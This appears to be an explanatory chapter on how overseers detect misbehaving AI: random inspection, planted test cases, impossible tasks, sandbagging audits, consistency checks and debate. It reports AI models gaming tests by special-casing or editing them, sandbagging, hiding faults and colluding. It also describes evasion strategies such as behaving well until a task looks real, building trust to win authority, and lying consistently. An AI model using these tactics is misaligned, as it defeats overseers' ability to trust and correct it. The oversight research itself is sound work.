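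The roads department could set a similar quota. If 30% of roads usually need urgent repair, the AI may label only 30 in every 100 as urgent. An honest AI would sometimes have to mislabel a few, because the number of roads that need urgent repair varies by chance. On average, the quota forces about four wrong labels with 100 roads, but only about 37 with 10,000.

But an AI can label the right number of roads urgent and still label the wrong ones. Jackson and Sonnenschein's participants want to save their claims for the cases that matter most to them, which are also the cases the group needs to know about. An AI that secretly favours one contractor would save its claims for that contractor's roads instead. Suppose the contractor would repair 10 of the 100 roads, and only 3 of those 10 are urgent. Without a quota, the AI could label all 10 urgent, along with the 27 urgent roads elsewhere. A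 quota of 30 forces it to drop 7 of those 27. This protects the budget but leaves seven dangerous roads unrepaired, though the department may notice when they start to break up.

### Random inspection

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s, in connection with arms-control agreements. In the simplest case, cheating brings a gain G if inspectors miss it and a loss L if they catch it. When they inspect with probability q, cheating does not pay if

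q > G/(G + L)

If a contractor can save $10,000 by laying thin asphalt but would lose $190,000 in future work when caught, inspecting more than 5% of jobs is enough to deter cheating. This works even if the contractor knows the rule, as long as it doesn't know which jobs the inspectors will choose.

The department has to keep inspecting even when it finds nothing. If each inspection costs $500 and catching a cheat saves $10,000, inspections pay for themselves only when at least 5% of jobs are dishonest. A department that inspects only when it expects to save money will cut back when cheating is rare, and contractors will start cheating again. A published rule that assigns inspections by lottery avoids this, if the department follows it.

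It is harder to say what an AI would lose. Kovařík and colleagues model a coding assistant that may want to insert security flaws. Developers give it 1,000 tests and, if they catch no sabotage, use it 10,000 times. If the AI cannot tell tests from real use and gains only from successful sabotage, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and inserts about 10 flaws if it does. With twice as many tests, the AI would sabotage half as often and insert about 5 flaws if it passed, but its chance of passing would still be 37%.

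In this model, a pass is moderately good evidence that the AI is honest. Because an honest AI always passes, a pass would lower a 50% suspicion to about 27%. But if some real tasks contain unmistakable signs that they are not tests, a dishonest AI may do best to behave perfectly until it sees one. It then passes every test, so the developers learn nothing from testing it further. It may also choose sabotage that looks like an honest mistake.

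### Acting unpredictably

A lottery protects an inspector because the opponent cannot predict the draw. Some people conclude more broadly that a weaker party should behave erratically. In *Diagonalization*, Habryka considers an opponent that can predict everything a weaker player will do, including how the player will react to being predicted. Against such an opponent, the weaker player can do no better than minimax play.

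In rock-paper-scissors, minimax play means choosing each move by rolling a die the opponent can't see. This wins a third of the time on average, even if the opponent knows the method. A player who just tries to be surprising may do much worse. One commenter objects that if the opponent has predicted you, your erratic move may be the one it wanted. The commenter recommends taking fewer kinds of action and keeping to protocol, since hackers often succeed by pushing a system or an employee into an unusual situation. This seems the better advice for an overseer. The department should choose inspections by lottery but follow fixed rules for approving payments.

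Accidental noise in what a player observes does not protect it the way deliberate randomness does. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes a goalkeeper who learns from unreliable reports about where a penalty taker prefers to shoot. Under fairly general conditions, a kicker who knows how the goalkeeper learns can still gain an advantage. The advantage is limited because the game is zero-sum. At a standard learning rate, it grows with roughly the square root of the number of kicks, so 100 times as many kicks bring only about 10 times as much extra success.

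### Stored-up trust

Sometimes an opponent that passes the test is harmless. A sender in the ultimatum game could imitate a random sender perfectly only by paying the receiver in full. Echenique and Shmaya give a more general version in *You won't harm me if you fool me*. They construct a test that always passes a true theory, and passes a false one only if adopting it would do no substantial harm compared with keeping the decision-maker's original theory. An overseer who uses such a test can be fooled about what the opponent knows without losing much.

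Like a randomised holdout, the comparison with the original theory doesn't show whether an honest adviser might have done far more. The opponent also remains harmless only if it keeps behaving as it did during the test. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges until a firmware update made them stop. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

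If an opponent could gain the same amount by cheating on any day, a dishonest one gives something up each day it behaves honestly, so a long honest record is good evidence of honesty. The record is much weaker evidence if the opponent may be waiting for a larger opportunity. The results so far may be entirely good for the overseer, but they also lead the overseer to grant the AI more authority.

The roads department could limit this risk by letting the AI's authority grow no faster than the benefits it has delivered. Suppose the AI saves $2,000 a day, or $730,000 in its first year. If it can never take more than its accumulated savings before someone stops it, the department will be no worse off than if it had never used the AI. But if the department is impressed enough by the first year to give the AI control of a $50 million budget, an AI that was waiting for this will have given up at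 most $730,000 to get it. The rule works only for losses that the department can measure in money, because past savings can't make up for a bridge that collapses with people on it.

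## Planting cases whose answers are known

An overseer who can't work out what honest results would look like can plant cases with known answers. Airports test luggage screeners this way. Software adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, and supervisors count how many each screener misses. The supervisors don't need to know how many real weapons pass through the airport, or why a screener missed one.

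### Known answers mixed into real work

The roads department could slip invoices with deliberate overcharges in among the real ones and count how many its AI approves. Staff would then cancel those payments. If an AI misbehaves in 1% of cases, chosen at random, the chance that n planted cases catch it at least once is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an AI misbehaves in 1% of cases, the chance of catching it at least once is 63% with 100 planted cases and 95% with 300. Kovařík and colleagues calculate that if an AI passes 1,000 such tests, a 50% suspicion that it misbehaves at this rate should fall to less than 1 in 20,000.

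Approving one overcharge proves little, because an honest AI makes mistakes too. The department can allow for this by planting the same overcharges under different suppliers' names. A careless AI should miss them equally often for every supplier. If the AI approves 10% of the overcharges from most suppliers but 30% of those from a supplier it favours, about 59 invoices in each group are enough to detect the difference, according to the holdout formula.

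These figures assume that the AI treats planted cases like real ones. If it recognises a planted case and behaves well on it, the department learns nothing from that case. If the AI recognises 90% of 300 planted cases, only 30 can catch it, and the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises all of them, adding more makes no difference. Antivirus companies have the same problem with honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract viruses. Kovařík and colleagues describe an arms race in which viruses check whether a target is a decoy and the companies build more convincing decoys.

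An AI that relies on telltale signs can also make mistakes. If tests are often recognizable and real work seldom has distinctive features, the AI may assume that any case without a telltale sign is real, and misbehave on it. The department will then catch it with the few planted cases that look completely ordinary, which it could make by copying old invoices and changing only the price.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

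An overseer can also set a task that is impossible without breaking a rule. For example, the department could ask its AI for the measurements from a bridge inspection that never took place. An honest AI would reply that it can't find any, and an AI that supplied figures would have made them up.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, applied this idea to programming. Programmers check their code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The researchers took 103 programming puzzles from a collection called LiveCodeBench and 349 repair jobs on real software from another called SWE-bench. They used an AI model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions, in two ways:

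- In a one-off task, one test expects a wrong result. If the code should return 4, the test demands 5.
- In a conflicting task, the tests demand both 4 and 5.

The agents had instructions to follow the written description, and to stop and report any faulty test. Any agent whose code passed a faulty test had therefore broken the rules, and nobody needed to read the code or judge the agent's intentions to see this. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that gave the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test, which is called special-casing.

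OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%, while GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. When the researchers let agents stop and hand a faulty task to a human, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but changed much less for Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks.

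The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests without modifying them, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flaw.

More recent models still cheat on these tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version.

| Model | Cheating on one-off tasks | Cheating on all impossible tasks |
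|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

None of them passed a conflicting task, because a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because Ghosh's agents had different tools and fewer attempts.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks. Sonnet had originally cheated on 22. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI would review the session, on 6 when told that a person would review the work, and on 1 when told not to special-case the tests. The plain instruction worked at least as well as the warnings, which suggests that much of the cheating came from misunderstanding what the user wanted. When asked for a final report, the models admitted the special case in all 55 instances of cheating,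 whereas Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 when they weren't asked.

Instructions don't always help this much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take shortcuts that researchers have planted in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. A prompt about valid methods lowered the average by only about six points. An agent can complete these tasks honestly, so someone has to judge whether each solution used the shortcut, a step that impossible tasks avoid.

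An agent that handles a planted case honestly when alone may still cheat in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An overseer should therefore plant cases in the setting where the agents work. The overseer should also keep any cheats on planted cases out of shared records, because other agents may copy them.

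Planted cases can also contain mistakes. Zhong and colleagues ran the original solutions and the unchanged code on the altered SWE-bench tasks, and removed any task that either one could pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) nevertheless reports that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Some of these may be impossible to pass even by cheating, which would make the published cheating rates too low. Wrongly labelling a task impossible would be worse for an honest AI, because it could complete the task and look like a cheat.

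A low cheating rate may not carry over to other work either. In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on altered easy tasks than on altered hard ones, but in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as puzzles such as Wordle got harder.

### Scoring worse than chance

An overseer can check whether an opponent is hiding what it knows by looking for results that are too bad to come from ignorance. Psychologists use this method to test people who may be faking memory loss. In a forced-choice test, each question has two equally plausible answers, and the person has to pick one. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right, so a person who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

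With 50 questions, the probability that a person who is guessing gets 16 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 16) = Σ C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0077, for k from 0 to 16

or about 0.8%. Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 50 questions right.

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing about it. Investigators reconstructed the crime and kept the details from him and his lawyer. The examiners wrote 25 two-option questions about the crime, such as how many times he had stabbed her in the chest. Ten forensic psychologists then tried to guess the answers, and the examiners dropped five questions because one option looked more plausible than the other. The man got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

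A person who was guessing would do that badly about 5.8% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, but as with flagged chess players, that chance also depends on the base rate. The result was only moderate evidence, though the examiners had other reasons to doubt him. If he had got the same share wrong on 50 questions, the probability of doing that badly by guessing would have been about 0.3%.

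A below-chance score is hard to explain innocently, but many people who fake never produce one. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies these tests catch 40–60% of fakers and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases. Most of the fakers who escape try to look as if they are guessing.

Examiners have some ways to catch these people too. The Test of Memory Malingering shows someone 50 drawings, then asks which drawing in each of 50 pairs they saw before. It looks difficult, but people with real memory disorders usually do well, so a score below 45 is already suspicious. The test works because examiners know how genuine patients perform. Orthey and colleagues tested students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind. They varied how faint the colours were, which should make no difference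 to someone who can't tell red from green. Among 36 students who saw the varied colours, 28% gave answers that depended significantly on faintness, compared with 5% of simulated colour-blind people.

The below-chance test has done poorly with small language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three of them to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. None scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects it was tested on, and the lowest score was 15.6%. When told to choose the least likely answer, two of the models scored as low as 2–3%, so they could avoid right answers but didn't when told only to do badly. The third model did badly by choosing the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. Comparing its choices with its normal pattern would have exposed the change, but an overseer can only do that with a record of the model's honest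 answers.

### Tests of sandbagging detectors

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a larger test of whether investigators can recognise deliberate underperformance. A red team of researchers prepared five language models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model on some tasks unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which the red team could use to prove that the models were capable of more. The other three were honest, although two of them had odd habits such as switching languages.

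The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and taking some measurements of the models' internals. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
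| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest but weak | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It even recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy. The rules rewarded confident accusations, so the team may have exaggerated its certainty, but its ranking was still badly wrong.

Yew is the most worrying false alarm. It was a copy of the small honest model the team used for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and was suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. An overseer who overestimates an honest model's ability can easily mistake its limits for sabotage.

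Reading transcripts and changing the prompts did not reliably separate the two groups. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one can't be detected from its behaviour, and Cedar's imitation was close enough that the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Some honest models improved more than Cedar when given a new prompt, even an irrelevant one. Asking models whether they are sandbagging is also unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model gave false confessions on 3 of 11 questions, although several other ordinary models gave none.

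Training worked best. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test problem, then measured its score on the whole test. This restored Cedar's full performance. It would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the task where Oak sandbagged, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak. Some honest models also improved, by about 10 points in two cases, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging.

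Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models this way before measuring their abilities, even models that no one suspects. The developer can get a better measurement without deciding which models are dishonest. But someone has to supply a correct solution, which may be impossible for a task that only the AI can do. The experiment also covered few models, and a password may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model has adopted for its own reasons.

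### How often models recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill by showing 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asking whether each was a test. If you picked one test and one real session at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

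In one part of the study, six models also mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. This could help an overseer, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in much of its real work.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody raises the subject. In Ghosh's experiment, models remarked that the task looked like a test in only 1 of 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice, but the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal readings showed the model considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise says that the model doesn't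 always voice such suspicions.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. Still, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

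Before relying on planted cases, an overseer could check them with Li and colleagues' method, by mixing them with real cases and asking the AI to tell which are planted. If the AI can tell, the planted cases need to be more realistic. Failure is reassuring only if the AI was trying to tell them apart.

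## Using rival AIs and consistency checks to expose steering

An overseer who has no test questions with known answers can still check whether an AI's answers to related questions are consistent, or ask a second AI to find fault with the first. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system. The judge only needs to notice that two answers can't both be right, or decide one disputed step in a long argument, without having to follow the whole strategy.

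### Answers that can't both be right

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could test a model that outperforms them. They used groups of questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other, even if nobody knows the answers. For one pair, they asked whether women will hold over half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether women will hold half or fewer.

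Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the first question and 75% to the second. Exactly one of the two outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. At least one of them is wrong by 7.5 points or more, and the overseer knows this without waiting until 2035. A bettor could profit by selling the forecaster a ticket on each outcome, for 40 cents and 75 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens, so the bettor collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1.

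Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned such guaranteed profits into a measure of inconsistency. In their version, prices move as the bettor trades. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p + q = 1. For 40% and 75% it is about 0.026. The researchers counted 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. A ten-point mismatch counts for more near certainty, so 89% and 1% score 0.057.

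Even very strong systems fail such checks. In chess, rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.05 in a fifth of the positions and by more than 0.5 in about one in 1,100. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela put the chance at 0%. A novice can see that one of these evaluations must be badly wrong. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

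Consistency checks also work on decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Language models have improved on the simplest consistency checks. In 2023, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of pairs. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two basic checks. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) still found many contradictions in a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. They note that forecasting systems usually answer each question separately, so they can't compare it with related ones.

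A contradiction is evidence of error, but not necessarily of steering. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes systems in which different language models each estimate the chance of one outcome. The question of which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor had three possible results, and three models gave them chances of 83%, 26% and 24%. These add up to about 133%, although no model contradicted itself.

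### A consistent liar

An AI can pass these checks and still mislead the overseer. Suppose the AI that runs the roads budget believes a contractor has a 40% chance of finishing on time, but reports a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 30% chance of finishing late. The figures add up to 100%, and the AI can answer any number of further questions as if the 70% were true. Answers can also be consistent but useless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their ten checks.

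In their tests, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, partly because better models are better at both. But adjusting one model's forecasts to remove contradictions did not reliably make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile GPT-5.1's related forecasts without training it for the task. This removed every contradiction they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate.

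Training a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its probabilities worked better. Contradictions fell by 82–90% and accuracy improved by 9.3%, compared with a 2.7% accuracy gain without the reasoning. Logic alone can show that contradictory answers include a mistake, but deciding which answer to believe takes some understanding of the reasons behind them.

An overseer can make it harder for an AI to lie consistently by including questions whose answers will soon be known. If the AI says that a contractor finishes 70% of jobs on time, the overseer should also ask it to forecast how many of next month's jobs will finish on time. If the 70% figure is a lie, the AI has to either contradict it or make a forecast that the results will soon disprove.

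### Letting a rival find the flaw

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more active method called debate, in which two AIs argue over an answer and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A rival says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the rival disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the company has a different version installed. A person can quickly check the installed version without understanding the rest of the program.

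If an argument has a million steps, the first AI can claim that both halves are correct, and the rival picks the half that contains an error. They split that half again, and after 20 rounds they reach a single step. If the rival can always find the error, lying is a losing strategy for the first AI. The judge needs to understand very little of the argument because the rival locates the error.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argued for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% with debate for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for AI judges.

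These judges lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting the hidden story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that later experiments in mathematics, coding and logic found debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. It also warns that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. In the paper's own tests on problems with checkable answers, debate helped weak judges.

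*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before each debate. People corrected their mistakes, and the less confident ones gained most. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Neither change is strong evidence by itself, since chance would produce differences this large about 4% and 7% of the time, respectively. Still, anyone who uses a weak AI as the judge should first test whether debate helps it, using questions with known answers.

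### Errors that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate that had come up in practice debates. A dishonest debater can use what they called an obfuscated argument, splitting an easy question into parts so difficult that the rival knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

Suppose x is the product of two very large prime numbers. A fast test can show that x is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. The rival knows one range must contain the smaller factor, but finding it would mean factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The rival has to guess, and will probably pick a range where the claim is true.

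Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the rival does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the last round, a person checks the answer directly.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while also saying that exactly one of them contains one. Suppose the prover bets that one of these estimates is too low. It gains 0.1 if the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 if it does. If the prover cannot locate the factor either, its expected gain is

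0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation earns nothing. The estimator needs a realistic idea of how likely each part is to be wrong, which is a much easier kind of understanding than knowing where the mistake lies. It works much like an overseer's baseline, because the prover can profit only by showing that the estimates are off.

### The stability condition

The estimator could abuse this rule by slightly doubting every part of an honest argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions remain reliable when each part is slightly doubtful. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

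Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof that depends on all 1,000 of its steps has a ρ of 1,000. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it could be that exactly one unknown step is false, and then the proof is certain to fail. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use the protocol for less exact claims.

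According to the theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and an estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can defeat a dishonest prover. If suitable arguments exist and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly. The overseer can also tell that training has failed if the prover's average payoff is below a known threshold.

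The theorem's practical value is uncertain. The original version contained an error, which the researchers corrected in July 2026 by redefining stability. Their proof shows that a good estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The bound on the estimator's computing needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts per round. For ten parts, that factor alone is about a billion. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

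### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the opponent gets stronger. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, and gave each model three. One measured general ability and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The others measured its skill at overseeing and at evading oversight in a particular game. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

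1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in the game itself wins one time in 11. If the 400-point gap is in general ability instead, its chance of winning can be higher or lower, depending on the game.

The researchers then estimated the results of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only 41% of the time. The table shows the estimates for an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

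| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find one hidden killer | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Pick the right side from a transcript | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI's simulated escape | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but it also has a higher baseline. A judge who guesses at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

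In debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability, as one would expect when each has to argue against another capable model. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents gained an advantage because more of their hidden flaws worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw from the overseer. The Wargames result shows that a weak overseer will still usually lose to an opponent that starts with a large advantage, even if overseers gain more from ability than opponents do.

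These figures are rough because Engels and colleagues extrapolated from fitted lines and told models to deceive rather than training them to. The overseers also judged words, code and plans, so the low rates are weak evidence of what they could have learned by comparing results with a baseline.

### Offers that sound too good

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a lie detector that compares what an offer is worth if the sender keeps it with what it is worth if the sender breaks it. They used CICERO, a Meta AI that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to value positions.

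The detector calculates three quantities. Here u is the receiver's expected score and v is the sender's. The first word in brackets is what the receiver does with the proposal, and the second is what the sender does with the promise.

- Bait = u(follow, keep) − u(ignore, keep), the gain that the offer seems to hold for the receiver.
- Switch = u(follow, keep) − u(follow, break), the receiver's loss if the sender breaks the promise.
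- Edge = v(follow, break) − v(ignore, break), the dishonest sender's gain from being believed.

The detector, a small neural network, combines these numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, it flagged 19 of the lies, about a quarter, and only one honest message. A language model given the message, the board and CICERO's predicted moves flagged nearly half of all messages, and more than 90% of those flags were wrong. On a larger collection of games, about 73% of the messages the detector flagged were lies.

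Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no specific proposal to evaluate. The detector also measures a player's incentive to break a promise, not whether the player intends to. Its one false accusation in the first test was against a player who could have gained by betraying an ally but kept the promise.

The detector can evaluate outcomes before they happen only because CICERO models the game well enough to estimate them. To check a contractor's offer this way, a roads department would need an equally good model of what road contracts are worth, and a reason to trust that model.

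Even a correct warning may not help someone who doesn't know what to do with it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), an AI selling a used car had orders to hide a fault that would cost about $6,000 to repair. A small monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer, another AI, when it detected concealment. The monitor relied on partly understanding the seller and did not compare results. Of 60 sampled warnings, 50 were correct. With one mid-sized buyer, the share of negotiations that ended without a sale rose from about 8% to 41%. But the smallest buyer still bought from the largest seller more than half the time, and many sales closed well above a fair price.

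### Telling a group about a hidden opponent

A warning can also do harm. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team. On each turn, they discussed four possible moves and voted. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that argued for weak moves. An outside overseer, a small language model trained on labelled examples of imposters, estimated how likely each agent was to be an imposter.

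The table gives the team's median advantage at the end of 20 games, in centipawns. A pawn is worth 100.

| What the honest agents knew | No imposter | Strongest imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +198 | −284.5 |
| That there might be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
| The overseer's estimates | +93 | +30.5 |
| Both | +33 | +31.5 |
| Nothing, but the overseer expelled suspects | not tested | +262 |

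With no imposter present, the estimates were nearly always 0% for everyone, yet the team played worse after seeing them. Many agents treated a teammate's 0% as proof of competence and deferred to the majority. Of the agents who had correctly backed the best move against the majority, 31% gave in without the report and 85% with it. In about one reading in ten, the agent took 0% as a sign of guilt. Some agents who had also heard the warning reasoned that if everyone else was innocent, they must be the imposter.

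The overseer did best when it silently expelled anyone it rated more than 50% likely to be the imposter. It recognised the strongest imposter in only about a third of its turns, but once per game was enough. It expelled the imposter in 89% of games and removed one honest agent across all 20 games. These results come from one model playing one type of game, but they give an overseer good reason to act on an alarm without asking the group to interpret it.

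The overseer could have told from the results alone that something was wrong, since the imposter lost the team nearly five pawns, but not which agent was responsible. It relied on its labelled examples to identify the imposter. A simpler detector based on pairs of words was almost perfect on early imposters but nearly useless after they adapted. The researchers' detector could adjust to a new imposter from 20 labelled messages, half of them from the imposter, but outside an experiment someone would first have to identify the imposter by other means.

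### Rivals that share errors or goals

A rival AI is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. Suppose two AIs check the department's invoices, and each misses 20% of the inflated ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the inflated invoices get past both. If they are copies with identical blind spots, 20% get past both, and the second AI adds nothing. If half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 11% get past both. Adding more AIs with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 10%.

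A shared false belief could also make debate misleading. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold. The experiment used questions with no agreed right answer, but the same effect could be harmful on factual questions. If both debaters believe something false, the one assigned to defend the truth will argue less well, and the debate may push the judge toward the false belief. Comparing experts fails in the same way when none of them is informed.

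Shared goals would be worse, because the rivals could then choose what to hide. Within the game, debate discourages this because each debater gains exactly what the other loses. But two AIs that both wanted the department to hand over more decisions might care more about that than about winning. They could argue over small invoices and never mention the large ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, but they do not study the problem.

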